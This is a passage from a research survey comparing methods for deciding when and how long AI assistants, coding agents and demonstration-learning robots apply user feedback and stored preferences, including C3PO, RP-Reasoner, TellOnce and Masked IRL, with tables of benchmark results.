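Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it also changed the model's behaviour a lot elsewhere, even though the prompt told the model to use the feedback only when relevant. Asking the model to reason about relevance first made it more cautious in both cases. Of the six methods, C3PO best balanced following the feedback where it applied with leaving other behaviour unchanged. The model tested is now old, but the same trade-off appears in later work on memory.

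The near-scope prompts teach the model that some questions about Python don't call for a bare snippet, so C3PO does more than filter by topic. But GPT-4 has to infer the boundary from the sentence of feedback alone, with no information about what the user was doing at the time. C3PO also trains on every piece of feedback it receives, so it treats all feedback as lasting. Someone who wanted no emojis in one particular email would have to say so in a way that keeps the remark out of training.

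Stephan and colleagues also trained separate adjustments for two pieces of feedback and added them together. In ten such pairs, the combined model followed each piece almost as well as a model with only that adjustment. Keeping a separate adjustment for each remark might make it easier to withdraw one later, although they didn't test this.

### Preferences kept in memory

A memory adds stored preferences to the model's input along with the new request, without changing the model. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The preference and the request both concern audio, so a search of the memory finds the preference, and the assistant may recommend fast tracks.

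Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs a stored preference with a new request and asks how the preference should affect the answer. The label Ignore means that the assistant should give a general answer, as with the sleep audio. Support means that it should offer suggestions based on the preference alongside general ones, and Dominate that it should keep to the preference. The researchers first generated everyday requests and then, for each request, preferences to fit the different labels. This produced 8,255 pairs, from which they checked more than 1,000 by hand and kept 953 for the test. The table shows how often people and models chose the right label:

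| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |

When the models should have ignored the preference, three of the four did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time, even though the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied. With several preferences at once, people labelled all of them correctly in 73 per cent of cases and the models in 2 to 6 per cent.

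Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5's low score fits this conclusion, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so current assistants may do better.

The way models generate text seems to cause part of the problem. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, stored preferences about other things made words like "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the answer shifted towards a party. In the written answers, the models rarely neglected a relevant preference. They much more often restricted the answer to the preference or added unnecessary suggestions.

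### Inferring what the new request means

Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, applies the reasoning of a pragmatic listener to the new request:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here q is the request, m is the stored preferences, and i is a possible intention, such as wanting the assistant to ignore a preference. The first factor is how likely a user with that intention is to phrase the request this way. The second is how plausible the intention was before the request. Someone who wanted a strong rhythm even at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep audio is evidence against applying the stored preference for strong rhythm.

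Nobody has a formula for how users phrase requests, so the method uses a language model. For each possible intention, the model generates the request that a user with that intention would have typed and rates how close it is to the real one. The method ranks the intentions by closeness and again by plausibility, then picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

Adding ranks is simple but discards the size of the differences between options. Suppose Ignore ranks first for wording and second for plausibility, while Support ranks second for wording and first for plausibility. The two tie, and the method chooses between them at random, even if the wording made Ignore a hundred times more likely than Support.

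RP-Reasoner still improved the answers considerably. With several stored preferences, it handled all of them correctly 24 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the best alternative prompt. It handled 52 per cent of the individual preferences correctly, up from 40 per cent. The average severity of errors fell from about 3.5 to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The researchers also tested RP-Reasoner on cases in which a large commercial assistant had failed. It handled every preference correctly in 73 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent for a plain prompt. Adding a reminder to consider whether each preference applied lowered the plain prompt's score to 13 per cent. Because the assistant had failed in all these cases, the test doesn't measure how often RP-Reasoner would spoil a good answer.

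RP-Reasoner infers the intention behind the new request but takes the stored preference as given, without checking whether the user meant the original remark to last. Suppose the memory contains "prefers JetBlue" and the traveller asks for a flight to Boston. The preference fits the topic, and nothing in the request counts against it, so the assistant will probably use it. A latent-horizon listener would instead use the original remark to estimate how many decisions the traveller had in mind.

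### What users think of answers that use their memories

Two other benchmarks from 2026 test for other misuses of memory. According to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues) tests for irrelevant personalization, repetition and flattery. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues) tests whether memories leak from one domain into another and whether they make a model flatter the user. Testing for repetition is useful because an assistant can apply a preference to the right task and still annoy the user by mentioning it every time.

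In RPEval, annotators decided when an assistant should use a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which dates from October 2026, instead asked the people the memories were about. Participants built a profile from their own ChatGPT history, which also supplied real questions they had asked. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with nine relevant memories and once without any. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people:

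| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Averaged across models, people preferred answers with memories by only a tiny margin even under the most cautious instruction, but the results differed widely between models. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48 per cent to 37 and GPT-5.2's by 44 to 35, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories by about 60 to 31. The value of a memory therefore depends a lot on how the model uses it in the answer.

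The questions weren't typical, because the researchers chose the 15 of each person's 100 recent questions for which the memories changed the answer most. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. Participants also tended to prefer longer answers with more headings, a preference that had little to do with memory.

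Automatic judges chose answers that used memories much more often than people did. Among the pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memories 45 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 67 per cent of the time, and Skywork, a model trained to score answers, chose it 81 per cent of the time. A developer who used such judges to train an assistant would probably teach it to bring up memories more often than users want. A simple model that the researchers fitted to people's judgments predicted 73 per cent of the clear preferences, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-5.2.

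In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that considers how long a preference should last. They constructed 200 user profiles from more than a million anonymized social-media interactions, and separated enduring preferences from short-term ones that may expire, such as interests tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation.

Their rule for telling enduring preferences from short-term ones relies mainly on repetition. An explicit reaction, such as a like, counts as one point towards a preference, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counts as half a point. An enduring preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term one needs only 3. Counting is sensible for likes but would work badly for remarks. A traveller who says "never book me a flight with a stop" has to say it only once to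 express a lasting preference, and someone who has flown the same airline 20 times may have had no alternative.

Jiang and colleagues also warn of an "over-personalization tax", in which models that get better at using what they know about a user may also use it too often. In their experiments, adding a memory system increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others.

### Corrections to coding agents

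Coding agents, which write and edit software for a user over many sessions, receive many corrections that should carry over to later work. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) first tested whether remembering these corrections is enough. They took 19 tasks from two months of one person's sessions, with 29 checks on whether the agent had followed an earlier correction, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing.

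Six models passed an average of 32 per cent of the checks without a reminder. The average rose to 42.5 per cent with Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, and to 55 per cent with all the user's rules in the prompt. It reached 70 per cent when a program also checked the work against the relevant rules. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. A violation is therefore poor evidence that an agent misjudged the scope of a remark, since it may have judged correctly and forgotten the rule halfway through.

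TellOnce turns users' corrections into rules. It checks each user message for signs of a lasting correction. If it finds any, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user wants, where the rule applies, and what its conditions and exceptions are. It has to support each rule with the user's own words.

Zhou and colleagues use examples to show which requests become lasting rules. "Refactor this file" is a task, and "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary limit, so neither becomes a rule. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. If the user once asked for concise answers, "be detailed this time" leaves that rule in place, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. When it is unclear what the user meant or how widely the instruction applies, the system stores no active rule.

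The system compares each new rule with the existing ones, so that a later correction can narrow or replace an earlier rule. Where it can, it also writes a check for the rule. A separate call to a language model labels test cases without seeing the intended labels. The system uses the check only if the two sets of labels agree and the check gives the right result in every case. In later tasks, the system selects the rules that apply, shows them to the agent and reminds it that the user's current instructions take precedence. If the work fails a check, the agent can revise it up to three times.

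In the main experiments, simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks and gave no corrections during the test. One benchmark, ClawArena, has agents work with information that changes along the way, and the other, MemoryArena, has them plan trips. The table shows how often the agents' work violated at least one applicable preference, with PGMem as the strongest rival memory system:

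| Benchmark | Model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

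Choosing the relevant rules lowered the violation rate by only 1 to 5 percentage points compared with showing the agent every rule. On ClawArena, checking and revising the work lowered it by another 15 to 16 percentage points.

These violation rates count only missed preferences, so an agent that applied every rule to every task would not be penalized for using rules where they didn't belong. The agents' task scores stayed close to those of the other systems, which suggests that misapplied rules didn't do much damage, but those scores don't measure unwanted changes in style.

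Zhou and colleagues measured misapplied rules in separate tests. One used 192 instructions, with each of 24 behaviours phrased in eight ways. With Gemma 4 31B, the system rejected all 48 instructions that concerned a single task, accepted 113 of the 120 that should last, and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly as well overall, while Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

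The other test, on 16 tasks, measured how well the system picked the rules that applied. With 47 stored rules, it found 93 per cent of those that applied, and 85 per cent of the rules it picked were relevant. With 497 rules, the figures fell to 80 and 70 per cent. For a task to which five rules apply, the system would find about 4.7 of them and add 0.8 irrelevant ones with 47 stored rules, but find 4 and add 1.7 irrelevant ones with 497. An agent won't necessarily act on an irrelevant rule, because it also sees the rule's conditions.

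The system's perfect record on temporary instructions probably overstates how well it would handle ordinary remarks, because the researchers worded each instruction to make clear whether it should last. People often leave this open. Someone who says "no emojis, please" while writing to their boss could mean this email, all emails to the boss, or everything. Sometimes a single word helps, as in a paraphrased example from the study where a user complains that the agent left debug files "again", which suggests that they want it to clean up every time.

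TellOnce stores no active rule in unclear cases, so it avoids turning a guess into a policy. A latent-horizon listener could be just as careful but still keep the remark as weak evidence of a lasting preference. A similar remark the next week would strengthen that evidence.

### Robots that ignore what an instruction leaves out

Robots that learn from demonstrations also have to interpret omissions. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had people show a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. A path that curves around the laptop could mean that the laptop matters, that the mug should stay near the person, or only that the demonstrator prefers curved paths. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" makes the meaning clearer.

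The robot describes each moment of the movement with 19 numbers, which give the positions of the mug, the objects and the person, and the angle of the robot's hand. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The resulting list of marks is the mask, m. During training, the system changes one irrelevant number at a time at random and penalises the reward model if its output changes:

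L_mask = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here s is the robot's description of the moment, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same description with its jth number changed, and r(s | ℓ) is the reward for someone who gave instruction ℓ. Training minimises this penalty together with the usual loss for inverse reinforcement learning.

Setting all irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but one mistake by GPT-4o could then completely hide something important from the robot. In simulation, this method did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, while the penalty still worked well. Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a system that used the instruction only as an additional input. In tests with a real robot arm, its regret was 45 per cent lower with GPT-4o's masks and 59 per cent lower with perfect ones.

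If the instruction is vague, such as "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person wanted the robot to avoid. Across six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right interpretation 76 per cent of the time.

Training with the mask teaches the robot that a person's position has no effect on the reward when the instruction is "stay away from the laptop". That was correct in the simulations, where irrelevant features had a weight of exactly zero. In a kitchen, the speaker may have left people out of the instruction only because nobody was standing near the path. If the robot is still following the instruction when someone sits down beside the laptop, the learned reward does not penalise it for carrying hot coffee close to them. The equivalent in the mushroom world would be training a tourist who hears "spotted is +1" to ignore colour.

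Each new instruction comes with a new mask, so a feature left unmentioned in one task isn't automatically ignored in the next. It would be ignored if the robot kept applying an old instruction in a new scene, or if a designer saved the mask in the user's profile. A more cautious version could follow the assumption Peng and colleagues used for flights and treat an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only for the values it had in the demonstration.

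### Robots that ask about neglected features

Merker and colleagues, whose robot asks about features that vary a lot between demonstrations, start from a formula that shows why it has to ask. They model the probability of a demonstration τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i in the demonstration, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behaviour. If a feature varies a lot, the person may not care about it (θᵢ = 0) or may not have paid attention to it (βᵢ = 0), and it is impossible to tell which from the demonstrations alone. To decide how much variation is suspicious, the researchers simulated demonstrators who either attended to each feature or ignored it, and compared the real demonstrations with both groups.

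In a study with 12 people, a robot asked for new demonstrations and named the feature it had neglected. Much of the benefit of naming the feature came from how the robot then used the demonstrations, relying on the new ones for that feature and the old ones for the rest. When the researchers had it weight all the demonstrations equally, the learned reward got worse by 0.017, even though the robot had named the feature. When they used the selective weighting for every way of asking, the results no longer differed significantly.

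When the robot's question named a feature, most people reported concentrating on it, while those who had only watched the robot move often misjudged which feature was the problem. But people didn't find the task easier when the robot named a feature. Only five of the 12 liked that version best, and another five preferred to watch the robot first.

New demonstrations require people to show again a feature they had trouble showing the first time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) describes a robot that instead asks people to choose between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, treats the neglected ones as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of its uncertainty is about the neglected features,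 it tends to show movements that differ in those, such as two paths at different distances from a person. It also tells the person which feature to focus on.

A standard robot starts with everything it concluded from the demonstrations, including its mistakes, and has to use its first questions to correct those mistakes. In simulation, the new starting point improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the new starting point and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked best together.

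Both methods use a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task, based on what people typically care about. Someone with an unusual wish, such as keeping the mug away from the apples, will probably never be asked about it.

### Intended scope or matching topic

A system can decide where to apply a remark by working out what the speaker meant it to cover, or by checking whether it seems relevant to the new task. The two approaches often agree, but they give different answers when a traveller choosing a flight says "the JetBlue one". That remark is relevant to every later flight booking, even if the traveller meant it only for the first.

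| System | What determines where it uses a remark or demonstration | Does it judge how long the speaker meant it to last? |
|---|---|---|
| C3PO (Stephan and colleagues) | GPT-4's reading of the feedback | No, all feedback lasts |
| RP-Reasoner (Feng and colleagues) | The wording of the new request and the plausibility of using the preference | No |
| TellOnce (Zhou and colleagues) | The user's words, including limits such as "this time" | Yes |
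| Masked IRL (Hwang and colleagues) | GPT-4o's judgement of which features an instruction concerns | No |
| Robots that ask (Merker and colleagues) | Variation between demonstrations, and a language model's judgement of relevance | No |

Of these systems, only TellOnce estimates both how long a user meant a remark to apply and what it should cover. It looks for limits in the user's words and context, but does not compare those words with what the user would have said if they had meant something broader. RP-Reasoner compares the user's words with alternatives, but only for the new request.

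The two ideas could work together. TellOnce already keeps the feedback that supports each rule. A booking assistant could also keep the list of flights the traveller was looking at and use it to judge whether they named the airline only to identify the flight.

Storing the options as well as the remark means keeping more personal data. Feng and colleagues warn that more precise use of memories could increase the risk of privacy leaks and make it easier to profile and manipulate users.
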